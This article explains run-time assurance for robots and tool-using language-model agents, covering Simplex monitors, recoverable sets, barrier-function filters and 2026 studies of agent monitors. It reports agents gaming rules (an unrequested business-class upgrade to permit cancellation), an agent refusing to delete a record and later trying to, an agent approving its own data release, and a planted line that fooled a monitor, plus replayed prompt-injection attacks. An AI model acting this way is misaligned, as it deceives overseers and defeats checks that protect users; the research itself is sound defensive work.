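# Extending Run-Time Assurance from Software Agents to Robots

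## What is run-time assurance?

Run-time assurance keeps a system safe during operation by checking a component that nobody could verify beforehand and overriding it when needed. In this field, "verified" means proved to meet a stated specification under stated assumptions. The unverified component is often the one that makes the system useful, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle through situations no hand-written program handles well. Engineers leave that component in charge as long as its actions are safe, but they place a much simpler mechanism between it and the motors and verify that mechanism instead.

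The technique is decades old, but recent AI has created new uses for it. A software agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling digital tools, for example to run a search, edit a file, or make a payment. An embodied agent is an agent whose actions move a physical body. Some embodied agents run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into robot motions.

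Nobody can currently verify such a model as a whole. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification scales badly to networks of this size, and that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to write down the property to prove. Testing does not fill the gap either, at least at the standard some industries expect. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure means one in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years).

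### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The learned controller, which is high-performance but unverified, proposes an action. The monitor decides whether the machine may carry it out. The fallback controller, which is simpler and usually verified, takes over when the monitor withdraws the learned controller's authority. The names of these parts vary between papers. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the fallback the "baseline controller", while Hobbs and colleagues list the same term among the names for the unverified part, so readers have to check which part an author means.

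The unverified part can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had fitted less than two years before, predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their running example, with the pilot as the primary controller, the prediction as the monitor, and the roll and pull-up as the fallback.

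It is tempting to have the monitor check only whether the next state is a forbidden one. For a machine with momentum that check comes too late. Consider a robot driving at a wall. Its safe set, the states that do not violate the safety requirement, contains every position short of the wall at any speed whatever. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, to take the tutorial's version, has not yet hit anything and is therefore in the safe set, though nothing can now prevent the crash. The monitor needs a smaller region, the recoverable set: the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system in the safe set from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger region the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set", which causes some confusion.)

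For the wall, a line of school physics gives the recoverable set. A robot that brakes at a rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops, so a state at distance *d* from the wall is recoverable when

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

Suppose the robot can brake at 2 m/s² and the monitor runs ten times a second. The robot is 1.5 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, and the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor reads the current state and the proposed action, and uses a model of the robot to predict that one cycle (0.1 s) later it will be 1.29 m from the wall, moving at 2.2 m/s. Stopping from there takes 1.21 m, 8 cm less than the distance available, so the predicted state is recoverable and the monitor passes the action on unchanged.

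A tenth of a second later, the learned controller proposes the same acceleration again. The prediction is now that the robot would end the cycle 1.06 m from the wall at 2.4 m/s, and stopping would take 1.44 m. A check of the safe set alone would allow the action because the robot would not yet have hit the wall, but the robot would no longer be able to stop in time. The monitor rejects the action and the fallback controller brakes, which leaves the robot 1.08 m from the wall at 2.0 m/s, where it needs 1.0 m to stop.

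The safety guarantee follows by induction. From any recoverable state, the fallback leads to another recoverable state, and the monitor allows a different action only if it also does so. So a robot that starts in the recoverable set stays there. The proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, so a team can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority.

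It also explains why the monitor checks states and does not judge whether the action was a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, contrasts this with a sorting program. An unverified fast sort can run under supervision because a small program can check its output, and a verified bubble sort takes over if the list is out of order or late. A steering command can't be checked for correctness in this way. Sha's rule for physical systems is to reject a command that might lead to instability and otherwise to assume it is acceptable.

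### Switching, filtering and the task

The robot in the example switched from full acceleration to full braking in one cycle. A safety filter intervenes more gently, changing the proposed action only as much as safety requires and leaving the learned controller in place. In the second cycle above, a filter would choose the acceleration nearest to the proposed one that still leads to a recoverable state, which means braking at about 1.3 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Many filters define the permitted actions with a control barrier function, a function of the state whose rate of decrease is limited to keep the system inside a chosen region.

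Hobbs and colleagues compare switching and filtering mostly on comfort, wear and computation. Switching can make a machine alternate rapidly between controllers, wear out its actuators and jolt its passengers. Filtering is smoother but needs more computation. The two also seem to differ in how much margin they leave. The filtered robot ends the cycle almost exactly on the edge of the recoverable set, while the switched robot keeps its 8 cm margin. A designer can add a buffer to a filter, but a filter that intervenes as little as possible will tend to use up whatever margin it has. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two by restricting individual actions for local violations and handing over control entirely when the assumptions behind the learned controller fail.

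The guarantee does not cover completing the task in either case. Safety means that nothing bad happens, so a robot that brakes before the wall and stays there until its battery dies has still met the requirement not to collide. In their study of a small ground rover, Phan and colleagues prove that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle. When the battery falls below a threshold, the fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it visited, even if targets remain. Visiting every target on time is a different kind of property, which Simplex did not traditionally handle and which has to be treated separately.

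The fallback determines how much of the task can still be done after an intervention. Sha's bubble sort finishes the work, but more slowly. Similarly, the Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, built on the older control laws of the 747, that can fly the aircraft. The normal flight controller must keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can handle. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of fallback "reversionary", as opposed to a "recovery" controller such as the F-16's, which has only one emergency manoeuvre and returns control as soon as it can.

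Users may switch off a monitor that overrides them too readily. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

### What the proof covers

A proof about the wall example would cover the monitor's arithmetic and the fallback's braking. It would assume that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², that the distance reading is correct, that the wall doesn't move, and that a decision arrives every tenth of a second. If the robot from the second cycle, 1.08 m from the wall at 2.0 m/s, rolls onto a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall, even though the proof is still valid.

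Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that the guarantees no longer hold when the deviation is significant. One remedy is to model the error as a disturbance with a known bound and prove that the system stays recoverable under every disturbance within that bound. This makes the recoverable set smaller and the robot more cautious, and someone still has to justify the bound. Published proofs rest on assumptions of this sort, even when the abstract mentions a guarantee without stating them. For example, the safety proof for the rover of Phan and colleagues assumes that obstacles do not move, and their framework treats the computing time of each component as negligible.

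The software around the two trusted parts also needs proof. Sha lists protection (faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the verified ones), timeliness (the verified ones run within their deadlines) and fault tolerance (they work correctly under every fault in a stated fault model). Even a correct braking routine can fail if the neural network can overwrite its memory or use up the processor time it needs.

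Some designs are a partial exception to the rule that the fallback must be verified. They let an unverified planner propose an escape route at every cycle, and the monitor simulates the route to check that it ends somewhere safe. If a new route fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. The proof then depends on the check and the stored route, and therefore even more on the model used in the simulation.

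Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance increases confidence in safety but does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller, even though the induction argument alone might suggest that the learned controller can be arbitrarily bad. They do not explain why at length, but the wet floor example illustrates the reason. A controller that drives at walls all day depends on the monitor's assumptions several times a minute, and sooner or later one of them will be false. The risk is lower for a controller that rarely approaches the edge of the recoverable set, because it rarely depends on those assumptions.

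They also advise against adding a monitor if a simple controller would meet the requirements or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. If the system is neither safety-critical nor mission-critical, the monitor may be a needless complication. It adds cost, more parts that can fail, more evidence to assemble for certification, and another target for attackers. Run-time assurance may be appropriate when a critical function requires a complex or neural controller that nobody can certify by ordinary means. A robot with a VLA working close to people seems to fit that description, while a robot that repeats one motion behind a fence probably does not.

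### From physical plants to software agents and back

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s for industrial machinery. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early description. Plants ran on commercial components whose vendors kept issuing new versions, some of them inevitably with bugs, and operators wanted to install these without stopping the process. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the method on a vapour deposition system, a standard type of semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The new controller was untrusted because it was new, whereas the neural networks that later took the same role were untrusted for a different reason.

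Work on software agents then borrowed the structure, and several papers from 2026 cite Simplex or related architectures. They mainly adopt the separation between the component that proposes an action and the component that permits it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate in front of the changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces an admission procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for the advice that language models give in industrial settings, applies the same separation and explicitly does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified architecture.

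The other parts of run-time assurance have been harder to apply to software agents. Foundation-model systems have layers of checks but typically lack a certified operating region and a verified fallback with formal switching conditions, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how agents fail. Their failures come from lapses in probabilistic reasoning and ignored protocols, whereas classical dependability engineering was designed for hardware faults and explicit logic errors. A software agent also has no braking distance, and without a comparable measure it is hard to tell which of its states are recoverable.

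Extending run-time assurance to robots is thus partly a return to physical systems. A robot has a position, a speed and a stopping distance, so the old mathematics still applies. But its controller is of a kind that engineers did not face in the 1990s. The deposition system ran one process in a chamber its engineers knew, whereas a robot with a VLA accepts any spoken instruction and works in rooms its designers never saw. Staying clear of a wall can still be written as an inequality between speed and distance, but "do not pour that into the baby's bottle" cannot. Even "maintain a safe distance", as Zheng and colleagues observe, has a precise meaning only once someone has specified the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings.

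## How does a monitor bound a software agent?

Each tool call that a software agent makes is a short structured message containing the tool's name and arguments. A monitor can sit between the agent and the tools, read each message before the tool runs, and block it. The monitor checks the calls and ignores what the agent writes about its intentions, because the two can differ. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes a test in which an agent was told to delete a patient's record. The agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but some turns later it tried to run code that would remove the record.

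### One call, step by step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind called SpecMonitor, which enforces two sorts of rule. A tool contract sets a precondition on the inputs to a single call and a postcondition on its result. A policy specification covers the order and content of several calls. A language model drafts both from the organisation's policy document and the tool descriptions, and people then check and correct the drafts. The monitor also keeps a trace of every call so far, with its arguments and result.

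Take the rule "no refund before identity is confirmed". As a formula over the trace it reads

∀*c*: refund. ∃*c′*: confirm_identity. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.customer = *c*.customer ∧ *c′*.result = true

In words, every refund call *c* must come after a confirmation call *c′* that returned "true" for the same customer. Suppose customer 52 asks a shop for a $40 refund on order A17, and the agent tries to pay it without confirming the customer's identity.

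| Proposed call | Trace the monitor tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order A17 | lookup | Allowed, since no rule restricts lookups |
| Refund $40 to customer 52 | lookup, refund | Blocked, since no confirmation comes earlier |
| Confirm identity of customer 52 | lookup, confirmation | Allowed, and returns "true" |
| Refund $40 to customer 52 | lookup, confirmation, refund | Allowed |

For the first refund attempt, the monitor first checks the precondition that the amount is positive, which $40 satisfies. It then adds the refund to the trace as a tentative entry, with a blank result because the tool has not run yet, and evaluates each rule that mentions refunds. It searches the trace for a matching confirmation and finds none, so it blocks the call before it reaches the payment tool and sends the agent a message with the broken rule and the missing step.

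On the second attempt the search succeeds and the payment tool runs. The monitor then checks the postcondition, for example that the tool returned a confirmation number. If the check fails, the monitor aborts the whole task, because the contract it relied on is wrong. The money may already be gone by then, so this last check can expose a bad contract but can't prevent the payment.

The safety argument has the same structure as the one for the braking robot. An empty trace breaks no rule of this sort, and the monitor allows only calls that keep the trace free of violations. The monitor doesn't need to account for a stopping distance, because an agent that does nothing adds nothing to the trace. The argument doesn't cover rules that require a later action, such as "after writing a file, read it back". An agent that stops after the write has broken that rule, and the monitor could not have prevented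 this by refusing a call. SpecMonitor checks for such unmet obligations when the task ends.

The monitor enforces the formula, which may differ from what the policy's writers meant. The retail rules that He and colleagues publish include "the user must be authenticated" before a return, but the printed formula requires only that the agent called a customer-lookup tool earlier, whatever the tool returned. Other rules close part of this gap. In an airline test without a monitor, an agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark's scorer gave full credit. The published cancellation rule requires an earlier lookup that shows business class, and a new lookup after the upgrade would apparently satisfy it.

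### Blocking a call and still finishing the task

Refusing a tool call prevents a violation but does not complete the customer's request, such as cancelling a flight. Soteria, the larger system around SpecMonitor, therefore has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program made of stages, tool calls and conditions that decide which stage comes next. An automatic program verifier checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a cancellation plan omits the check that the passenger has not already flown part of the trip, the verifier rejects it and reports the rule that failed. The agent can revise the plan up to eight times. While carrying out the plan, the agent sees the remaining steps as a list. It may depart from them because the monitor still checks each call.

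He and colleagues tried Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover airline bookings, retail orders, and longer jobs with files and terminals. No run with Soteria violated a rule, while the best result among the four alternatives was 93% of tasks without violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56% and 46.5% for the best alternative. Much of the retail gain came from getting the agent to act at all. Without guardrails, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human.

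The monitor provides most of the safety. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with a simple unverified plan and 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%.

That zero is evidence that the monitor works as designed, but little evidence that the rules capture the policy. He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is also uncertain for the smaller models. Over five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the file and terminal jobs, Opus finished 30% of tasks unrestrained, more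 than half of them with violations, and 19% under Soteria.

The check adds almost no delay because it is a search through a short list. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 without it, because the agent wasted less time on unproductive calls. Planning takes longer, with a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn of conversation, depending on the model. The slowest 1% of turns took more than 5 to 8 seconds. The cost of an airline task with Opus rose from $0.32 to $0.80.

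### Rules about place, time and meaning

Many policies restrict more than the order of calls. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, consider agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations. In their main example, an aircraft receives the protective medical marking, the agent amends the aircraft's load so that a free-text field mentions ammunition, and the aircraft then crosses the front line. Each step is allowed by itself. To block the crossing, a monitor has to store the marking, check the text and track the aircraft's position.

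The monitor keeps a model of the world and applies each proposed call to a copy of it. It checks the result against spatial, temporal and text rules, then either commits the change or discards the copy. Each set of rules yields one of four verdicts (satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated), and the worst verdict determines whether the change is committed. The "presumable" verdicts come from the text check, which only matches a list of cue words, so a paraphrase would defeat it.

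The spatial rules use one graph for both the terrain and the computer network, so the monitor can check some consequences of an action in advance. It blocks a data channel from opening if a casualty's record could then reach an unauthorised partner, even though the record has not yet moved. Of the software rules described here, this one is closest to a check of the recoverable set.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor on nine attack sequences they had designed. Each of its three sets of rules, used alone, let seven attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three sets together stopped every attack, provided the monitor also blocked presumed violations. A guardrail that judged each call without any history missed six of the attacks and refused a third of the legitimate work. Nine attacks are too few to support a rate, so the researchers also generated 400 random scenarios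 in each of two domains. The monitor missed no attack and refused no legitimate sequence in these scenarios, but they were variations on the same designs.

A scripted planner ran through 400 simulated evacuations, without being told the rules on releasing records, to test how much the monitor interfered with the mission. Without the monitor, the planner broke a rule in 77% of runs and delivered the casualty's record in all of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of runs. The monitor blocked at least one action in 308 runs. In 80.5% of those, the planner found a permitted alternative, using a median of two extra tool calls. In the rest, no permitted destination was within reach, so giving up was the right outcome. Each check took about 5 microseconds, not counting the language model or the network.

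One trial used a real but small language model, with only 12 runs per condition. Under a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden outcome in 6 runs without the monitor and in none with it. But the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 under attack. The planner could work around these refusals, but they seem to have mainly disrupted ordinary work.

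### Replaying recorded attacks

Attacks that a team designs against its own rules will make the monitor look better than it is, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, avoided this problem by using attacks that others had recorded. The team replayed the logs of two public benchmarks through an existing monitoring program. AgentDojo contains runs in which instructions hidden in emails or documents are meant to divert an agent, and STAC contains chains of individually harmless calls that together cause harm. The team wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky action. The risky actions were deleting things, disabling protections, making payments, sending data out and operating devices.

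The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, including 79% of those in banking, where the agent's task is to move money. Most of these false alarms occur because an AgentDojo agent receives one instruction and then works alone. The user never has a chance to approve anything, so a rule against payment without approval forbids every payment. In τ-bench, where a simulated user stays in the conversation, more than half of the logs contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

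A rule that actually used the history was more precise. When the monitor flagged only payments to payees absent from earlier account records, false alarms in banking fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%.

A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. Either would be early enough for a monitor to block the harmful call. But the team only replayed logs, so the monitor did not stop any attacks, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents would still have completed after a block or what they would have tried next.

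### Steering the agent back to safety

All of these monitors respond to danger by refusing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can also be dangerous. For example, if an agent steering a car stops responding in front of an obstacle, the car will hit it. Their guardrail, ReGuard, adapts the fallback controller from control theory and learns both when to intervene and what to do instead.

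They define failure by outcomes in the world and not by the wording of the agent's output. A margin function *ℓ* measures the distance to failure, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will ever meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

*V*(*z*) = max over policies of [ min over *t* ≥ 0 of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ) ]

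Here *z* is the agent's internal representation of the situation, built from recent observations and actions, and *s*ₜ is the true state of the world at time *t*. The situations where *V* is at least zero form a recoverable set, defined by the best possible fallback rather than a particular one. A second function, *Q*(*z*, *a*), gives the value of taking action *a* and then acting as safely as possible. ReGuard allows the agent's action if *Q* is positive and otherwise replaces it with one from its recovery policy, which aims to maximize *Q*.

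In one shopping test, a cart holds seven items totaling $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. An unguarded 8-billion-parameter Llama model first removed the items at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check of single actions would not have flagged any of them. But after the third, the cheapest cart the agent could reach with its two remaining removals cost $50.99, so that removal had taken it out of the recoverable set. It eventually checked out at $118.98.

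For situations described in text nobody can calculate *Q* exactly, so Pandya and colleagues train a model to estimate it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which reports the margin after every action. Training moves the estimate towards

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) *ℓ*(*s*⁺) + *γ* min{ *ℓ*(*s*⁺), max over *a*⁺ of *Q*(*z*⁺, *a*⁺) }

where the plus sign marks the next step and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. The minimum carries the low value of a later crash back to the earlier action that made it unavoidable.

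In a simulated driving task with text descriptions of the road, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The best competitor without privileged information did so in 44.4%, and a guardrail that could read the simulator's true state did so in 85.2%. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a conventional guardrail that flags danger and stops. It had the fewest crashes because the simulation ended whenever it raised a flag, but the car reached its goal no more often than without it. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash on the next step, and by then it was often too late to recover. A monitor therefore has to flag danger while its fallback can still recover, which ReGuard achieves by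 training the two together.

Neither ReGuard's monitor nor its fallback is verified, so it lacks the central element of a Simplex architecture. It also tends to err by missing dangerous actions. It flagged only 56% of the driving actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover. It needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many software tasks do not have.

### What software monitoring relies on

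Monitors that work by refusing calls depend on five conditions: every action passes through one interface, actions are discrete, the agent can wait for the check, a blocked call usually leaves the world unchanged, and the monitor can read the relevant state exactly. Each condition can fail, but software often meets all five, which is why checking calls against a list can be so effective.

When Kekatos and colleagues audited their evacuation system, they found three tools that could place a casualty's record somewhere without triggering the spatial rules. The rules were correct, but an attack that the monitor had blocked still succeeded in another way. They concluded that complete enforcement depends on the set of tools as well as the rules. They added a test that tries each record-placing tool on a forbidden destination, which is feasible with only five such tools. A general-purpose tool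 is much harder to cover. For example, a rule from He and colleagues for terminal work forbids destructive commands by searching for a few fixed spellings, but a terminal offers many other ways to delete a file.

**Discrete actions.** A refund is one event with a customer and an amount, and the monitor can inspect all of it before it happens. A script is also one call, but it may have hundreds of effects. Even a simple call can change several facts at once, and a monitor that logs those changes as successive events will miscount its time windows without raising an error. Rules about the sequence of calls also cannot assess free text, and about 29% of the STAC cases are harmful only because of what a message says.

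A customer who waits eight seconds for a refund loses very little. The evacuation agent has less time to spare, because an urgent casualty must leave within an hour and clearances expire. The automatic check is fast enough, but under one setting the monitor refers presumed violations to a human operator, and a permitted launch could become forbidden before the operator answers.

Refusing a call is harmless when it leaves the situation as it was. If a monitor blocks a refund, the money stays where it was and the agent can try again. Refusal can cause harm when earlier calls have left a job half done. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the monitor then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight even though the agent obeyed every rule. This is partly why He and colleagues verify the plan before the first call. Refusal also fails when the situation gets worse by itself,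 as with the moving car, and it does nothing about irreversible harm from a call the monitor has already allowed.

The monitor writes the trace itself, so it has an exact record of the agent's calls. The state of the world after those calls is less certain. Soteria's proofs assume that tools behave as their contracts state, and the guarantee for the evacuation system does not cover changes that the monitor cannot observe, such as a colleague editing the same database by hand.

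The trace can also contain falsehoods. In the replay study, Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line of text in the material the agent reads. In 94% of the banking runs that the monitor had flagged, this line made the attacker's account pass as a known payee. It misled only the monitor, because the researchers were replaying old logs without running a language model. They then changed the monitor to trust a payee only if the name came back in answer to a lookup that the agent had issued. This cut the rate from 94% to zero and lost no detections, though it would not help against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

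The evacuation agent could falsify the record more simply by approving its own request to release a casualty's data. Its tools included the one that grants this authority, and this approval satisfied the temporal rules. The monitor now records who issued each approval and ignores the agent's own.

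## How does a monitor bound a learned controller on a robot?

A moving robot keeps moving when a monitor blocks a motor command, so the monitor must supply a replacement command early enough to work. The calculations below assume perfect sensors and a monitor that acts without delay, which no real robot has.

### When the fallback must take over

The stopping distance from the wall example, *v*²/(2*a*), comes from braking for *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2. A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² stops in half a second and travels 0.375 m. The fallback controller has to take over before the distance *d* to the obstacle falls to that value. At twice the speed, the robot would need four times the distance, 1.5 m.

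The monitor still accepts an action only if the next state is in the recoverable set. If it runs ten times a second, it therefore lets this robot keep its current speed when the distance is at least 0.525 m, and accelerate at 1 m/s² when the distance is at least about 0.58 m.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to apply this rule. The one that needs the least computation is to shrink the recoverable set in advance by the furthest the state can move in one cycle, then check only the current state. This check ignores the proposed action, so it would override a learned controller that was already braking. If the robot's model is deterministic, the monitor can instead simulate one cycle with the proposed action. If the model includes uncertainty, the monitor has to calculate all the states that might result and require all of them to be recoverable.

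### Computing the recoverable set

For the braking robot, the recoverable set is a one-line formula in two variables. Most robots have no such formula, so engineers use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start from a small set of states, calculate where the fallback could take the system from there, add those states to the set, and repeat. Once a round adds nothing new, the fallback can never take the system out of the set, so if the set contains no forbidden state, all of it is recoverable.

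This gets hard as the number of state variables grows. One family of methods solves an equation on a grid that covers every combination of values. At 100 values per variable, the braking robot needs 10,000 grid points, and a drone with 12 variables (position, orientation, and the rates at which both change) would need 10²⁴. Other methods avoid the grid but work only for certain kinds of systems. Hobbs and colleagues mention geometric methods, which typically need linear equations, and an automated search that works when the equations of motion are polynomials but takes a moderate to high amount of computation. These methods can also find regions much smaller than the true recoverable set.

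The time reachability analysis takes depends on the kind of equation as well as the number of variables. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) calculated where seven simulated robots might end up during a planned manoeuvre, allowing for small disturbances. The robots had 28 state variables in total, but the calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop because each robot followed linear equations. The paper calls reachability analysis intractable for large nonlinear systems.

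Many robots also switch between modes, such as gripping and releasing. For systems that mix continuous motion with such jumps, exact reachability is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. Tools therefore calculate an enlarged set that contains every reachable state. The result is still sound, because if the enlarged set contains no forbidden state, neither does the true one. But the errors add up with each round of calculation, and the tool may then prove only a small region safe. The monitor will then take control earlier than it needs to, in states from which the fallback could still have kept the robot safe later.

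Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this caution by extending the proven region while the system runs. In their teaching example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the learned controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The prior analysis proves only the range from −1 to 2. When the learned controller proposes an action that would take *x* to 4, the monitor analyses whether the fallback would return safely from there, finds that it would, and adds the new states to the region.

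At 6 the same analysis fails, because the fallback's rules would let *x* keep rising past the limit. The program then searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the proven region. It finds "down, down", verifies it, and adds it to the fallback. Another repair extends the region to 8. A robot that lacks the computing power for this can switch to the fallback for now and run the analysis later. Maderbacher and colleagues also handle requirements with deadlines, such as requiring a car that leaves its lane to return within two seconds. They believe no earlier Simplex design had enforced such requirements. Their proofs assume that linear equations describe the machine within each mode.

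Instead of computing the set, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the proposed next state and check that it breaks no requirement and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. For the braking robot, this means simulating about half a second of braking. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit method. It needs only one simulation per check, even for a robot with many state variables, and it works better when the surroundings change because the robot only has to update the simulation.

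However, the check relies on the model for the whole manoeuvre, and a small error at the start can grow large by the end. The simulation also samples the motion at separate moments, so it could in principle miss a brief violation between them. Engineers can shorten the simulation by doing more work beforehand to compute a larger end region.

### Limiting the action with a barrier function

A safety filter for the same robot starts from the distance that would be left over after full braking:

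*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The state is recoverable when *h* is at least zero. A switching monitor does nothing until *h* is about to become negative. A filter based on a control barrier function limits how fast *h* may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The designer chooses *γ*, a positive constant with units of 1/second. The robot may use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty, more slowly as it runs low, and not at all when none is left. Even if *h* always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it decays exponentially, as *h*(0)*e*^(−*γt*), and never reaches zero.

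To turn this into a limit on the command, let *u* be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/*a*)*u*

The condition then becomes −*v* − (*v*/*a*)*u* ≥ −*γh*. For a robot that is moving forwards, dividing by *v* and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ −*a* + *aγh*/*v*

When the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and is 1 m from the obstacle, *h* is 0.625 m. With *γ* = 2, the acceleration limit is −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 m/s². If the learned controller commands +1 m/s², the filter changes the command to braking at 0.5 m/s². With *γ* = 4, the limit is +2 m/s², and the same command passes unchanged.

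The table shows what happens to that +1 m/s² command at several distances. In every row the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, and the switching monitor runs ten times a second.

| Distance (m) | Switch (m/s²) | Filter, *γ* = 2 (m/s²) | Filter, *γ* = 4 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.0 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 0.75 | +1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 0.375 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, and at the edge of the recoverable set it demands full braking, just as the switch does.

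A robot with several motors and several obstacles needs the general form. Hobbs and colleagues write it as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over all *u* in *U*, subject to *A*ᵢ(*x*)*u* + *b*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *i*

Here *x* is the robot's state, *u*_des is the learned controller's command, and *U* is the set of commands the motors can carry out. Each constraint comes from one barrier function. The braking robot has a single constraint, with *A* = −*v*/*a* and *b* = *γh* − *v*.

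The guarantee requires that obeying the constraints keeps the robot inside the chosen region, and that some available command obeys them from every state in that region. For the braking robot the second condition holds because full braking is always an option when *h* is at least zero. In other cases the program can have no solution:

- If a shove pushes the robot forward until *h* is −0.05 m, then with *γ* = 2 the filter demands braking at 3.2 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver.
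- If the designer assumed brakes of 3 m/s² and a wet floor halves them, the filter will ask for the impossible near the edge.
- If an obstacle ahead requires *u* ≤ −0.5 and a cart close behind requires *u* ≥ 0, no command satisfies both, although each constraint is easy to meet alone.

The conflict between the obstacle and the cart is easy to overlook because the condition Hobbs and colleagues give tests each constraint separately, which is enough for one constraint but not for several. Engineers therefore need to prove that the constraints are compatible or decide beforehand what the robot does when the program returns no answer. Full braking is an obvious choice, but it turns the filter back into a switch when the situation is worst.

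### Returning control to the learned controller

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed one unrecoverable action stayed disabled until somebody turned it back on. Under that rule, a delivery robot would finish its round on the fallback controller after a single mistake. If the robot instead switches back as soon as the danger has passed, it may alternate between controllers many times a second.

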